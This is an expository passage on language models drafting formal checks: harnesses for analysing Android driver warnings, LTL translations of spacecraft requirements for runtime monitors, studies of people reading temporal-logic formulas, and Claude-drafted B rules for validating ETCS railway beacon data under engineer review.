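Even without a sample or a test, a model may add limits of its own. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm this can do in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*. They worked with warnings about possible bugs in Android device drivers, and most of the warnings were false alarms. For each warning, a model wrote a *harness*, a small C program that prepares the inputs and calls the suspicious code. An analyzer called Eva then checked whether any of those inputs could cause the error. If none could, the system dismissed the warning.

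In one driver, a user supplies a number, the code checks that it isn't above 16, and a loop uses it to fill an array with 16 places. A model could easily assume that the number lies between 0 and 16 and write that range into the harness. Eva would then correctly find no error within the range. But the user can send any 64-bit integer, and the driver keeps only the lowest 32 bits after the check:

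```python
n = -(2**32 - 17)
print(n > 16)        # False, so the driver accepts it
print(n % 2**32)     # 17, so the loop writes past the end of the array
```

A range that is too narrow causes false rejects in a validator but false accepts in a harness, where the analyzer never checks the dangerous values outside the range.

The 200 warnings included 40 confirmed bugs. When GPT-5.5 chose the input values, the system dismissed 9 of the 40, 8 of them because the range was too narrow. Li and colleagues then had the model identify only which variable was an input, and a fixed routine assigned that variable every value its C type can hold. With this change, the system dismissed one of the confirmed bugs.

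A model can still narrow a range afterwards. In one harness, it gave an index its full range and then added a line that stopped the program if the index was too high. Two mechanical checks look for this:

- The *assignment check* reads the generated code and rejects any numeric input with a constant or a range that the model chose.
- The *entry check* compares the values an input can have just after the harness sets it with those it can have just before the driver code begins. If any have disappeared, the harness has removed them, and the model must revise it.

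Limits inside the driver don't count, since they are part of the real program. Further checks confirm that the analysis reaches the suspicious operation and doesn't skip reported steps. With all the checks in place, the system dismissed none of the 40 bugs with any of four models, but still dismissed 49% to 64% of the false alarms. Li and colleagues had debugged the checks on the same 200 warnings, although with a different model, so new warnings might expose gaps. The range checks also don't cover relationships between inputs, such as a length that the harness always sets to match a buffer.

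A C type gives an input's full range, but it can't show what an engineer meant by a vague rule. In *CCTU* (2026), a model-written validator for "Markdown format" required a heading, a list and emphasized text together, and people had to relax it to accept any one of them. Asking the model several times and looking for disagreement does not reliably reveal this kind of vagueness. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, found that models often repeat the same wrong interpretation, on 32% of the tasks in one widely used programming benchmark.

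Tests written by a model may not expose the choice either. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, had three models write 600 test suites for tasks that each had one deliberate gap, and 42.7% of the suites contained no test that could distinguish the two readings. He instead proposes having a model list the open questions in a rule and write two throwaway programs for each question, one per reading. The computer searches for an input on which the programs give different results, and a person chooses the right result, which becomes a permanent test. For the depot, one program could accept only the types in the sample and the other any type, and the engineer would decide whether "tanker" should pass. On 40 tasks, two models produced a usable test of the intended question 85% and 90% of the time. However, each task had only one planted gap, and an engineer with a real rule would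 be asked only about the gaps the model had listed.

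## Aerospace requirements written as temporal logic for monitors

FlyCatcher's checkers need memory because the children a node should have depend on what the program did earlier. Many engineering rules also depend on earlier events. "After a low-pressure alarm, the pump must stay off until an operator resets it" can't be checked on a single record, because whether the pump may run depends on whether there has been an alarm since the last reset. Engineers can write such a rule as a formula in temporal logic, and a program can turn the formula into a *monitor*, a validator that runs alongside the system and reads its events as they happen.

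Translating a requirement into the correct formula is the hard part. GPT-4o correctly translated fewer than half of 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems when it worked directly from each sentence, and 88% when it had to break the sentence into parts first. Most of the wrong formulas had valid syntax, and experiments suggest that people are poor at spotting a wrong formula by reading it.

### Four operators and a monitor

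*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) describes a run of a system as a sequence of steps. At each step, some basic conditions are true, such as "alarm" or "pump off". Four operators connect the steps:

| Formula | Read as | True at a step if |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next p | p is true at the following step |
| F p | eventually p | p is true now or at some later step |
| G p | always p | p is true now and at every later step |
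| p U q | p until q | q is true now or later, and p is true at every step before that |

With → for "if ... then", the pump rule becomes G(alarm → (off U reset)). A tool can translate such a formula into a small machine that remembers only what it still needs to know. For this rule, that is whether an alarm is waiting for a reset:

```python
def monitor(log):
    waiting = False
    for step, rec in enumerate(log, 1):
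        if rec["alarm"]: waiting = True
        if rec["reset"]: waiting = False
        if waiting and not rec["off"]:
            return f"violated at step {step}"
    return "still waiting" if waiting else "satisfied"
```

If a log ends without a required reset, the requirement has been violated. While the system is still running, a missing reset only means there is no verdict yet. Standard LTL describes runs that never end, so it doesn't cover logs that do. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) uses a version for finite logs, in which anything that must happen eventually has to happen before the log ends.

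Monitors are useful when nobody can prove in advance that a system is safe, for example because it contains a neural network or operates in an unpredictable environment. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, expects language models to make monitors easier to write, but warns that subtle flaws in a generated formula could undermine the safety the monitor is meant to provide.

### 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems

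*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses requirements from a controller that turns a spacecraft or its solar panels towards the Sun, and from a system that manages thrusters and fuel. The sentences average 43.7 tokens, almost three times as many as in the academic test sets, and 63% have at least two layers of nested conditions, compared with 10% in those sets.

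Two annotators from a team of aerospace engineers and verification researchers independently translated each requirement into LTL. The experts settled any differences by discussion, and a senior engineer reviewed the resulting formulas, which served as the reference. The team left out requirements with explicit time limits, such as a response within 5 seconds, because LTL has no clock.

Given only an instruction to translate, GPT-4o produced 49 correct formulas out of 112. It found 98.5% of the basic conditions, so most of the errors came from how it combined them. Ma and colleagues print two examples. In the first, a navigation system in "valid mode" has an output that "will be set" to one of four types of computation. With shortened names, the formulas are:

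```
GPT-4o:     G(valid → (out=reverse ∨ out=low ∨ out=fast ∨ out=high))
Reference:  G(valid → (F out=reverse ∨ F out=low ∨ F out=fast ∨ F out=high))
```

GPT-4o's formula requires an output at every step in valid mode, including the first. Suppose the system enters valid mode at step 1 while still computing, then sets the output to "reverse" at step 2. GPT-4o's formula rejects this log at step 1, but the reference accepts it because it only requires an output eventually. The error can only cause false rejects, since an output at the current step also satisfies the reference.

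However, the reference formula would be of little use in a live monitor because it sets no deadline. Even after an hour without an output, one could still arrive in the next second, so the monitor can never report a violation. Ma and colleagues mainly intend their formulas for model checkers, which examine a model of the system, including its endless runs, before anyone builds or launches it. The study excluded requirements with deadlines in seconds, but nested "next" operators can express a short deadline if the steps have a fixed length. For example, G(valid → (out ∨ X out ∨ X X out)) requires an output within two steps.

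### When "unless" becomes "and not"

The second example concerns a spacecraft that calculates its orientation from two inertial navigation modules. While both are in use, the input angle must be a 60/40 weighted average of their readings "unless the system switches to single module or GPS signal is restored". The formulas, again shortened, are:

```
GPT-4o:     G((dual ∧ ¬single ∧ ¬gps) → average)
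Reference:  G(dual → (average U (single ∨ gps)))
```

GPT-4o reads "unless" as "and not", so its formula judges each step separately. The reference creates an obligation that lasts until one of the two events ends it. Its monitor is the pump monitor with different names, and GPT-4o's is the same program without the variable `waiting`. Two steps are enough to make them disagree:

| Step | dual | single or gps | average | GPT-4o's formula | Reference |
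|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | no violation | no violation |
| 2 | no | no | no | no violation | violated |

At step 2, the system has left dual mode without switching to a single module, and GPS is still missing. The angle no longer comes from the average, and nothing has replaced the average in the way the requirement allows. GPT-4o's formula accepts this because it has no condition for steps outside dual mode.

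The reference formula also has a fault. "Until" requires the second event to happen eventually, but "unless" doesn't. If both modules work to the end of the flight and GPS never returns, the spacecraft meets the requirement, but the reference rejects the finished log. LTL has a *weak until*, written W, where p W q is true even if q never happens, as long as p stays true forever. With W in the reference, the two formulas would agree on every log in which dual mode lasts until a switch or the return of GPS. GPT-4o's version is therefore less wrong than the study suggests, and five experts apparently missed a distinction that language models often miss too.

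### Taking a requirement apart

Ma and colleagues' remedy, Req2LTL, has the model build a tree, which an ordinary program then converts to LTL. They illustrate the tree with this rule: in valid mode, if the temperature exceeds 50, a warning light must eventually come on. The procedure has six steps:

1. The model looks for a phrase that sets the scope of the whole requirement, here "in valid mode", and separates it from the rest. If there is none, it assumes "always".
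2. It builds the top of the tree. A mode becomes a condition under "always", which gives G(valid → ...).
3. It looks for a temporal operator in the remaining clause, such as "eventually", and puts the rest of the clause beneath it.
4. It splits the clause at words such as "if", "and" or "until" and treats each part separately.
5. It checks whether each part is a single condition. If not, it rephrases the part and returns to step 3.
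6. It writes each single condition in a fixed form with a component, a variable, a relation and a value, such as "temperature > 50".

A program then checks the tree's structure, for example that "always" has exactly one branch and "if" exactly two. Fixed rules turn each node into its LTL operator, so the model never has to write a long formula from start to finish.

The order of steps 3 and 4 can matter. Ma and colleagues describe their example as having an implication under "eventually". Taken literally, that gives the first of these formulas, while the sentence means the second:

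```
G(valid → F(temp > 50 → light))
G(valid → (temp > 50 → F light))
```

If the temperature is 60 at step 1 and 40 at step 2, the first formula holds even if the light never comes on, because the condition "the temperature exceeds 50" is false at step 2. Both trees would pass the program's check.

The study compares Req2LTL with direct translation and three earlier tools. NL2LTL is a package from IBM Research, nl2spec builds a formula from translated fragments of the sentence, and NL2TL replaces the conditions with placeholders before translating. The table shows the share of the 112 formulas that two experts judged equivalent to the reference.

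| Method | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translation | 43.8% | 34.8% |
| NL2LTL | 55.4% | 54.0% |
| nl2spec | 56.3% | 54.5% |
| NL2TL | 65.2% | 58.0% |
| Req2LTL | 88.4% | 86.6% |

All of Req2LTL's formulas had valid syntax. It did about as well as NL2TL on short academic sentences, so the gain comes from long, nested requirements. With GPT-4o, accuracy fell to 65.2% without the tree and to 58.9% when the model had to produce the whole tree from a single prompt, so the tree alone doesn't explain the gain. Nobody outside the project can repeat the test yet, because the requirements are confidential.

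Ma and colleagues attribute the 13 remaining errors to ambiguous or incomplete wording. One requirement calls for a heading adjustment "as soon as possible" after a command. The model wrote F ("eventually"), and the experts wanted X ("at the next step"). How soon the next step comes depends on how often the system records one. It comes within 10 milliseconds in a log with 100 records per second, and within a second in the coolant log. The requirement gives no time limit, so an engineer has to supply one.

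Experts corrected all 13 formulas within ten minutes by editing a diagram of the tree. They apparently already knew which formulas were wrong, so the exercise doesn't show how many errors an engineer would find in a new set.

Newer models do better, even without a special procedure. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six models two worked examples and 15 requirements from public software documents, with five attempts at each. First attempts were correct 63% of the time for GPT 5-mini, the weakest, and 83% for GPT 5.2, the best. These requirements differ from the spacecraft ones, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

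The hardest requirement was short. It allows a manual override except during two conditions, abbreviated EMCON and HERO, and only 5 of 30 attempts got it right. GPT 5-mini wrote a formula of this form:

```
G((auto ∧ ¬emcon ∧ ¬hero) → X override_allowed)
```

This formula requires the override to be allowed when neither condition applies, but it doesn't forbid the override when one does. During EMCON, the left side is false, so the formula holds whether or not the override is allowed. Enforcing the exception requires a formula that forbids the override when either condition applies, such as G((emcon ∨ hero) → ¬override_allowed).

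### What LTLGuard and NeuroNL2LTL guarantee

Two tools from 2026 add automatic checks to the translation. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) is designed for companies that don't want to send confidential requirements to an outside provider, so it uses small models that run locally. It finds solved examples that resemble the new requirement and adds them to the prompt. While the model writes, a filter blocks most output that would break LTL's grammar, and a parser reports any remaining errors. A solver then checks whether all the formulas can be true together. If they can't, it returns a conflicting subset.

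Valid syntax was much easier to achieve than correct meaning. On 70 test requirements, the full system raised Mistral-7B's share of valid formulas from 10.0% to 92.8%, but only 38.5% were correct. The best result, with Qwen2.5-14B and a slightly different setup, was 78.6% correct. Accuracy also depended heavily on the stored examples. On a separate set of 36 hard requirements, it fell from 75% to 50% when Andresel and colleagues removed examples with the same structure as a test item.

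The examples can also settle an ambiguity. "Whenever a and b do not hold" could mean that both are false or that at least one is. The tool followed whichever reading was in the stored example, so a company could use the examples to record what its own phrases mean.

One test of the solver used three requirements that contradict each other: every request must be granted, no request shall be granted, and some request will be made. The model translated the second as G(¬request), which means that no request is ever made. The solver reported a contradiction, and the conflicting formulas exposed the mistranslation. Without the third requirement, the solver would have found no contradiction, because a system that never receives a request satisfies the other two. In another run, the model joined correct formulas with "or" instead of "and", which removes the contradiction.

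In *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026), a language model writes stylized English, such as "always, if p, then eventually, q", and a program converts it to LTL. A checker then rejects any formula that no run can satisfy or that every run satisfies. Quansah and Bonnah prove that converting a formula to this English and back preserves its meaning, and they confirmed this on 15 million formulas. The conversion rules printed in the paper have no brackets, so "always, p and q" could mean G(p ∧ q) or (G p) ∧ q. The software presumably adds brackets, since its repair step looks for unbalanced ones.

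The guarantee therefore covers only the steps after the model has interpreted the requirement. In the final stage of training, the reward depended on valid syntax, these two checks and how little repair the output needed. Unlike the reward for the Ishigaki models, it didn't depend on whether the output agreed with a correct answer.

On a test set from thirteen fields, 86.2% of the outputs passed all the checks, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference, so about two thirds of the formulas that passed were wrong. The test is difficult, with some formulas nested more than twelve levels deep, and older general models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse, at 15.4% or less. The checks caught only 28.4% of the wrong formulas, which matters more here than the low equivalence score.

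Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 of the errors that got through. In 41, an operator applied to the wrong part of the formula, as in the two versions of the warning-light rule. Another 28 had the wrong temporal operator, most often from a mix-up between "until" and "weak until" or a related operator. A formula with either mistake usually still describes a possible system, so it passes a satisfiability check.

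### Can people tell whether a formula is right?

If automatic checks can't establish what the engineer meant, somebody has to read the formula. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well people do this with *signal temporal logic* (STL), which adds numerical values and time windows to LTL. Of the 62 participants, 13 were familiar with formal methods.

Each participant saw 30 maps from a game of capture the flag, each with a set of STL rules for the blue team's robots, and had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win. There were three possible answers: yes, no because a plan could follow the rules and lose, and no because no plan could follow them. The rules appeared as a raw formula in some tasks and as English text or a decision tree in others.

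The average score was 45%. Half the rule sets in the pool were valid, so a person who answered "yes" every time would have averaged about 50%. Participants were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed the blue team to lose. In a review of generated validators, that tendency would lead to false accepts. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan.

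Participants preferred the English version but didn't score significantly better with it. Those familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but were just as confident when they were wrong.

In a follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, including Siu, tried to make people engage more with the rules by having some participants draw example routes before answering. Some of them got feedback on whether their routes followed the rules, and others did not. Average accuracy was 65%. There were only two possible answers this time, so guessing would have given 50%. Accuracy did not differ significantly between these groups and one that only read the rules, but drawing routes roughly doubled the time people took.

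These experiments are limited evidence about engineering reviews because most participants were new to the logic, all were new to the game, and they worked alone, without the organised review that railway companies use for signalling rules. Still, they give reason to doubt that a plain-language explanation is a sufficient safeguard. Newcomb and Ochoa recommend such explanations, along with timeline diagrams, but didn't test either on readers. Quansah and Bonnah report that people rated their generated explanations fluent and accurate, but this doesn't show that a reader would notice when the underlying formula is wrong.

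Judging a single log may be easier than judging a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), in which students and researchers who knew LTL decided whether traces satisfied a formula. These participants were right more often than the capture-the-flag players, though their training and the simpler choice of answers may explain part of the difference. Like the players, they had more trouble recognizing a mismatch than a match.

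Roy and Huang go further by showing the person example traces instead of formulas. Their program keeps a list of candidate formulas, finds a short trace on which two of them disagree, and has the person judge whether that trace is acceptable. The method is much like the one Mitsui proposed for vague rules, but it uses sequences of events instead of single inputs. In one example, a robot must deliver each object before picking up another. The program presents the sequence "pickup, pickup, deliver", and the user rejects it, which eliminates every candidate that allows that sequence.

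In tests on 36 formulas, the program always found the right one when it compared all the candidates, using fewer than seven questions on average after ten initial traces. Another program stood in for the user and always gave the right answer. A person would make mistakes, and one wrong answer could eliminate the correct formula.

*Choose, Don't Label* (2026) reports a study of a related task, in which 18 computer science students answered questions that a tool used to work out which program they wanted. They were significantly more accurate with multiple-choice questions about the intended behaviour than when they judged inputs and outputs. The tasks involved editing text and images, not temporal logic, but the result suggests that the form of the question matters as well as the choice of example.

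For the navigation requirement, an engineer would need to answer only two questions. May the system stop using the average if dual mode drops out while GPS is still missing? Is a flight acceptable if both modules work to the end and GPS never returns? The first question separates GPT-4o's formula from the reference, and the second exposes the fault in the reference. The engineer can answer both without knowing LTL, but somebody first has to find the logs behind them, for example by comparing several independent translations of the same sentence.

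## Railway signalling data checked by formally stated rules

Trains depend on data that engineers set before any train runs, such as the position of each track beacon and the speed limit over each set of switches. In *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, Lecomte and Germain (2026) describe how Claude drafted 82 rules for checking such data at their company, CLEARSY, in France. CLEARSY sells the solver that applies the rules.

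Seven of the 42 rules tested on a station with planted errors reported a violation, and the team had planted every one of those violations. The paper gives no evidence that the other rules can reject anything. In July 2026, engineers were still reviewing what Claude had written.

### The wrong speed at La Milesse

The European Train Control System (ETCS) shows drivers their speed limit in the cab and can brake a train that goes too fast. Beacons between the rails, called balises, send short messages to passing trains. On some lines, a computer called a radio block centre also radios trains their speed limits and permission to proceed. Much of the equipment is standard, but each line needs its own data, and a wrong number in that data reaches every train that uses the line.

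On 22 December 2019, a high-speed train from Paris to Rennes crossed a set of switches near La Milesse at 165 km/h, where the limit was 100 km/h. The driver had obeyed his display, which showed 170. Nobody was hurt. According to the official investigation, BEA-TT's *Rapport d’enquête technique sur la survitesse d’un TGV à La Milesse* (2021), an operator had typed 170 instead of 100 while copying the technical plans from paper into a file. Typing in the data for the whole line had taken a month of eight-hour days.

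Two people then checked the file against the plans. In the data for that radio block centre, the first found 23 errors and the second found another 10. Both missed the incorrect 170, which is the usual speed limit for changing tracks on French high-speed lines, so the first checker had missed 11 of the 34 known errors. One checker found the same mistake at two other sets of switches, but the supplier, Hitachi Rail STS, had no procedure for passing on such findings.

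The later checks used the faulty file as their reference. People compared the generated configuration with the file, and a program compared the final code with that configuration. Laboratory tests confirmed that the radio block centre sent the stored speed, but nobody compared the stored speed with the plans. In April 2017, a test train was supposed to use the switches, but it stayed on its original track.

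BEA-TT recommended that Hitachi study formal methods, which use mathematical logic to show that data or software meets its requirements. CLEARSY had offered this kind of checking for years. According to its product page *Documentation & Certification*, manual checking takes several months for up to 100,000 items of data and 1,000 rules. CLEARSY (2025) reports that it automated more than 260 checks for Paris metro line 6 and can rerun them on each new version of the data.

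### Claude drafts, the solver evaluates, engineers review

CLEARSY writes its rules in the *B mathematical language*, which consists of set theory, logic, relations and arithmetic. The language is part of the B method, a way of developing software with mathematical proofs. This project uses only the language because track data are constants, not a program.

In B, a function is a set of pairs. If beacons b1 and b2 belong to group G1, the function `group` contains the pairs (b1, G1) and (b2, G1), and `group(b1)` is G1. `dom(group)` is the set of all beacons that have a group. A rule that begins "for every beacon in dom(group)" therefore skips any beacon without a group, unless another rule requires every beacon to have one.

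The work proceeds in four steps:

1. A Python program exports track data from CLEARSY's ETCS simulator, which the company uses for training and testing. It produces a data file and a schema that gives the type of each field.
2. Claude reads the same database through a restricted interface and drafts the rules, along with helper definitions that fetch fields or calculate intermediate values.
3. The CLEARSY Data Solver applies each rule to the data and lists any counterexamples.
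4. Engineers review what Claude wrote, the exported data and the counterexamples.

Claude can read the database and propose edits through the interface, but its drafts become part of the rule set only after the solver has run them and a person has approved them. CLEARSY gave Claude only its own demonstration data and no customer data.

Claude also helped write the export program and the parsers that read the rule files. The solver is certified as a T2 tool, one of the classes in railway software standards, but Lecomte and Germain point out that the translators around it are not certified. If the export program drops a beacon, the solver will give a correct verdict for a track without that beacon, which may not hold for the real track.

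The team has 324 automated tests that parse files and regenerate them. These tests find lost or damaged content, but they can miss an error that the parser and generator share. For example, if both swap the same two fields, the file comes back unchanged.

An established import tool could replace some of this custom code. *Type-Safe Validation of XML Railway Data in B* presents a typed translation from XML, a common format for railway data, into B. The translation is part of ProB, a constraint solver that the CLEARSY Data Solver also uses. Types would prevent some binding errors, such as treating an identifier as a number, but they wouldn't necessarily catch a position measured from the wrong starting point, because the correct and incorrect positions are both numbers.

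### The beacon distance rule, from clause to verdict

Beacons that are too close together can interfere with each other and leave the train too little time to process each message. UNISIG's *FFFIS for Eurobalise* (2023), a specification by Europe's main signalling companies, sets the minimum distance between any two consecutive beacons according to the line's maximum speed:

| Maximum speed of the line | Minimum distance |
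|---|---|
| up to 180 km/h | 2.3 m (2.6 m between two standard-size beacons) |
| up to 300 km/h | 3.0 m |
| up to 500 km/h | 5.0 m |

CLEARSY's rule is simpler. Two beacons in the same group and on the same *edge*, a stretch of track between two nodes in the track plan, must be at least 5 m apart. In ordinary notation, a rule of this kind says that for all beacons a and b:

group(a) = group(b) ∧ edge(a) = edge(b) ∧ pos(a) < pos(b) → pos(b) − pos(a) ≥ 500

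The number is 500 because the solver is set to two decimal places and multiplies every numerical field by 100. Suppose two beacons in a group are at 12.00 m and 16.50 m. The solver receives 1,200 and 1,650, finds a difference of 450, which is less than the required 500, and reports the pair as a counterexample. If the rule had 5 in place of 500, it would accept any two beacons at least 5 cm apart. This is the same mistake as in `wrong_unit`, but here it causes false accepts. Lecomte and Germain report that early distance rules used unscaled values or the wrong types until the team corrected them.

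The condition pos(a) < pos(b) keeps the solver from checking each pair twice. But because the comparison is strict, the rule never compares two beacons if somebody enters the same position for both. To catch this error, the rule would need ≤ and the condition a ≠ b, because with ≤ alone each beacon would be compared with itself and fail.

For each pair that meets the conditions, the solver has one statement to prove. The rule takes about seven seconds on a database the size of CLEARSY's demonstration scenarios. The verdict settles whether the data satisfy the formula, but the formula differs from the European clause in several ways:

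| Two consecutive beacons | European clause | CLEARSY's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m apart, same group, line speed 160 km/h | allows | rejects |
| 4 m apart, same group, line speed 400 km/h | forbids | rejects |
| 1 m apart, different groups | forbids | doesn't compare |
| 1 m apart, same group, different edges | forbids | doesn't compare |

The rule may be meant to reject the first pair, since Lecomte and Germain describe it as CLEARSY's specialization of the clause, and a company may set a stricter limit. Another rule may cover beacons in different groups. The team still had to write some checks, including those across edges.

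The rule is also hard to trace to its source. Lecomte and Germain cite section 7.5 of the specification, but the 2023 issue has no chapter 7, and the distances are in section 5.6.3. They worked from an earlier version, whose numbering may differ.

The plain-language version of a rule can also be wrong. CLEARSY's product page gives an example rule that beacons "should be less than 2 meters apart", but the European minimum is 2.3 m, so no pair could satisfy both. This is probably a slip in a marketing text. Still, a language model given this sentence could translate it perfectly, and the solver would then reject every properly spaced pair.

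### Coverage: 147 rules, 43 checkable, 22 written

*Coverage* is the share of the applicable rules for which a validator exists. The building and vehicle studies scored models on rules that the researchers had selected, which doesn't tell an engineer how much of a real rulebook the checks would cover. Lecomte and Germain give the full count. They list 147 rules from four of the European specifications and sort them by what a check would need:

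| Subject | Rules | Checkable from the track data |
|---|---|---|
| Track geometry | 43 | yes |
| Content of beacon messages | 45 | no |
| Behaviour of the equipment on the train | 30 | no |
| Operating procedures | 19 | no |
| Encoding of messages | 10 | no |
| Total | 147 | 43 |

Claude had drafted 82 rules, of which 22 came from the catalogue. Those 22 cover 51% of the catalogue's 43 checkable rules and 15% of all 147. The other 60 are engineering and integrity rules, which require, for example, that no beacon has a negative position and that platforms don't overlap. They may well be useful, but counting them towards coverage of the catalogue would wrongly raise it from 15% to 56%.

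The boundary between checkable and uncheckable rules is less clear than it appears in the table. The table lists message content as uncheckable, but the export program can decode four types of message, and the team has run three rules that Lecomte and Germain call "telegram-content rules".

The total of 147 also depends partly on Claude, which helped extract the rules from the specifications. If Claude overlooked a clause, the catalogue lacks it, and the coverage looks slightly better than it is. A second reader could check for such gaps by independently extracting the rules from a few chapters and counting how many are missing from the catalogue.

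Some rules are missing because they are in documents other than the four sources. For example, UNISIG's *Dimensioning and Engineering Rules* (2023) has several requirements that a program could check from beacon positions and line speeds. Consecutive beacons in a group may be at most 12 m apart, so that a train quickly detects a missing one. No beacon from another group may stand between the first and last beacons of a group. A train at the line's top speed may pass at most eight beacons in 0.8 seconds, or about 67 m at 300 km/h. Some of CLEARSY's 60 other rules may cover these requirements, but the coverage figure doesn't count those rules.

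### The seeded test and the verdict "nothing to check"

The main test used a fictional station in which the team had planted violations. The solver applied the first 42 rules in about five minutes:

| Verdict | Rules |
|---|---|
| Passed | 28 |
| Failed | 7 |
| Nothing to check | 7 |

The seven failed rules produced eight counterexamples. They concerned the order of beacons within a group, a beacon outside its edge, a link to a beacon group that didn't exist, a linking distance outside its range, and three values that should have been positive. Lecomte and Germain say that every failed rule matched a planted violation. They don't say how many violations they planted, so the test doesn't show whether the rules missed any.

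The 28 passes are weaker evidence, because a distance rule with 5 in place of 500 would also have passed. The beacon distance rule isn't among the seven that failed, so the published results don't show whether it can detect beacons that are too close together. Running it on two beacons 4.99 m apart would be a simple way to check.

The station contained no loops (cables along the track that also send messages to trains), so the rule on their maximum length had nothing to check. In ordinary logic, "every loop is short enough" is true when there are no loops, and many programs would report a pass. CLEARSY's solver reports `NONE` instead. There are at least three possible reasons for this verdict:

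- The station really has no loops.
- The export program lost them.
- The rule looks for them under the wrong name.

Only the first is harmless, and a pass would hide the other two. The coolant check has the same weakness. If someone runs it on a day when the pump was off, every record passes, but the result gives no information about the pressure.

`NONE` applies to a whole rule, however, so it doesn't reveal that a rule has skipped some of the items it should have checked. This Python version of the beacon rule shows how that can happen:

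```python
def min_distance(beacons, limit=500):        # positions in hundredths of a metre
    pairs = [(a, b) for a in beacons for b in beacons
             if a["group"] == b["group"] and a["edge"] == b["edge"]
             and a["pos"] < b["pos"]]
    if not pairs:
        return "NONE"
    return "OK" if all(b["pos"] - a["pos"] >= limit for a, b in pairs) else "KO"
```

def beacon(group, edge, metres):
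    return {"group": group, "edge": edge, "pos": round(metres * 100)}

close = [beacon("G1", "e1", 12.0), beacon("G1", "e1", 16.5)]
split = [beacon("G2", "e1", 398.0), beacon("G2", "e2", 1.0)]
good  = [beacon("G3", "e1", 50.0), beacon("G3", "e1", 56.0)]

print(min_distance(close))            # KO
print(min_distance(close, limit=5))   # OK, because the limit isn't scaled
print(min_distance(split))            # NONE
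print(min_distance(split + good))     # OK
```

If edge e1 is 400 m long and e2 begins where e1 ends, the two beacons in `split` are 3 m apart and break the 5 m limit. If they are the only beacons in the data, the verdict is `NONE`, which might prompt someone to investigate. If the data also contains a pair that meets the limit, the verdict is `OK` and nothing draws attention to the violation. Reporting the number of pairs compared alongside the verdict would help, because an engineer who knows that the station has two groups would wonder why the solver had compared only one pair.

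An empty error list shows, at most, that the items the solver examined satisfy the rules as written. The data could still break a rule that nobody has written, or one that had nothing to check because the export lost something. CLEARSY (2020) therefore claims too much in its leaflet for the solver when it says that if no error appears, "the correctness of the data set is guaranteed".

The team had also begun testing on a database it hadn't deliberately damaged. Three rules passed on this database, which describes a single-track line with three signals and six beacons. The team still planned to run all 82 rules on three databases. CLEARSY built those databases itself and expects few violations, so the run will mostly measure speed and how often rules have nothing to check. It won't show much about how many errors the rules would find in a customer's data.

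### Claude's errors and the rejected scenario

Lecomte and Germain list three kinds of mistake in Claude's drafts. Some drafts called an *accessor*, a function that fetches a field from the data, with the wrong number of arguments. Others mixed up positions along one edge with positions in the whole network, or had distance conditions that were too broad.

A program can check the number of arguments before it looks at any data. Confused positions are more dangerous because the rule still runs. A beacon 398 m along the 400 m edge and another 1 m along the next edge are 3 m apart, but subtracting their edge positions gives 397 m, so the rule accepts them. Beacons at 10 m on the first edge and 12 m on the second are 402 m apart, but the same subtraction gives 2 m, so the rule rejects them.

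Even the word "distance" can be ambiguous in these specifications. UNISIG measures the distance between two groups of beacons from the last beacon of one to the first beacon of the next. The *linking distance* is measured between the beacons numbered 0 in each group, and trains use it to know where to expect the next group. If one group has beacons at 0, 3, 6 and 9 m and the next begins at 100 m, the distance between the groups is 91 m and the linking distance is 100 m. UNISIG warns engineers not to confuse the two, which a language model could easily do.

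The paper gives no example of a condition that was too broad. One would be a distance rule that compares beacons on two parallel tracks, which would also run but would reject beacons that no single train passes in succession. Lecomte and Germain say that the tools or a reviewer caught all these mistakes, but not which caught what or how many there were. If reviewers found most of the confused positions, the project depends much more on human review than on the solver.

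The paper describes a scenario file that Claude wrote for the simulator. The file had valid syntax and survived a round trip through the parser, but the simulator would not load it. The paper presents this as the clearest example of its approach working, because a formal tool rejected a plausible but invalid result.

The simulator refused Claude's file because it lacked two required fingerprints, which are short codes that a separate program calculates from the content. This makes the refusal less convincing, since a perfect scenario without fingerprints would also have failed. If a script had added the fingerprints to a scenario with an unsafe speed limit, this check wouldn't have stopped it.

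### Eight review targets

CLEARSY already required a second engineer to check every rule that a colleague wrote. For this project, Lecomte and Germain extended the practice to Claude's work and set out what reviewers must examine:

| What engineers review | Who reviews it | Reasons to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Table linking clauses to rules | signalling engineer and B specialist | a clause is missing or misread, or a rule covers more than its clause |
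| Draft rules | B specialist | the rule is too broad or too narrow, or has a type or unit error |
| Accessors and intermediate definitions | B specialist | wrong number of arguments, confused positions, types that don't match the schema |
| Helper calculations | B specialist | side effects, a loop that runs once too often or too seldom, numbers too large after scaling |
| Database from the simulator | signalling engineer | unknown origin, customer data, missing fingerprints |
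| Exported data and schema | engineer for the export program | content changes in a round trip, content disagrees with the database, wrong type |
| Scenarios written by Claude | signalling engineer | the simulator won't load the file, or something looks wrong when it runs |
| Counterexamples from the solver | B specialist and signalling engineer | the rule is at fault and not the data, the location is unclear, or no repair follows from it |

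The first two rows address whether a formula means the same as its clause, which the solver can't check. A company adopting this process would benefit from having a signalling engineer review the draft rules too. A B specialist can confirm that a formula requires 5 m within a group, but may not know that the clause also applies between groups.

The last row applies only when a rule fails. Lecomte and Germain say people should also review passes and "nothing to check" verdicts, but the table has no row for either. If a rule wrongly rejects a beacon, the counterexample goes to two people, who can trace the problem to the rule. There is no counterexample when a rule wrongly accepts a beacon, so the error remains unless somebody noticed it when reading the rule. Reviewing a sample of passes, or testing each rule on data it should reject, would catch some of these errors.

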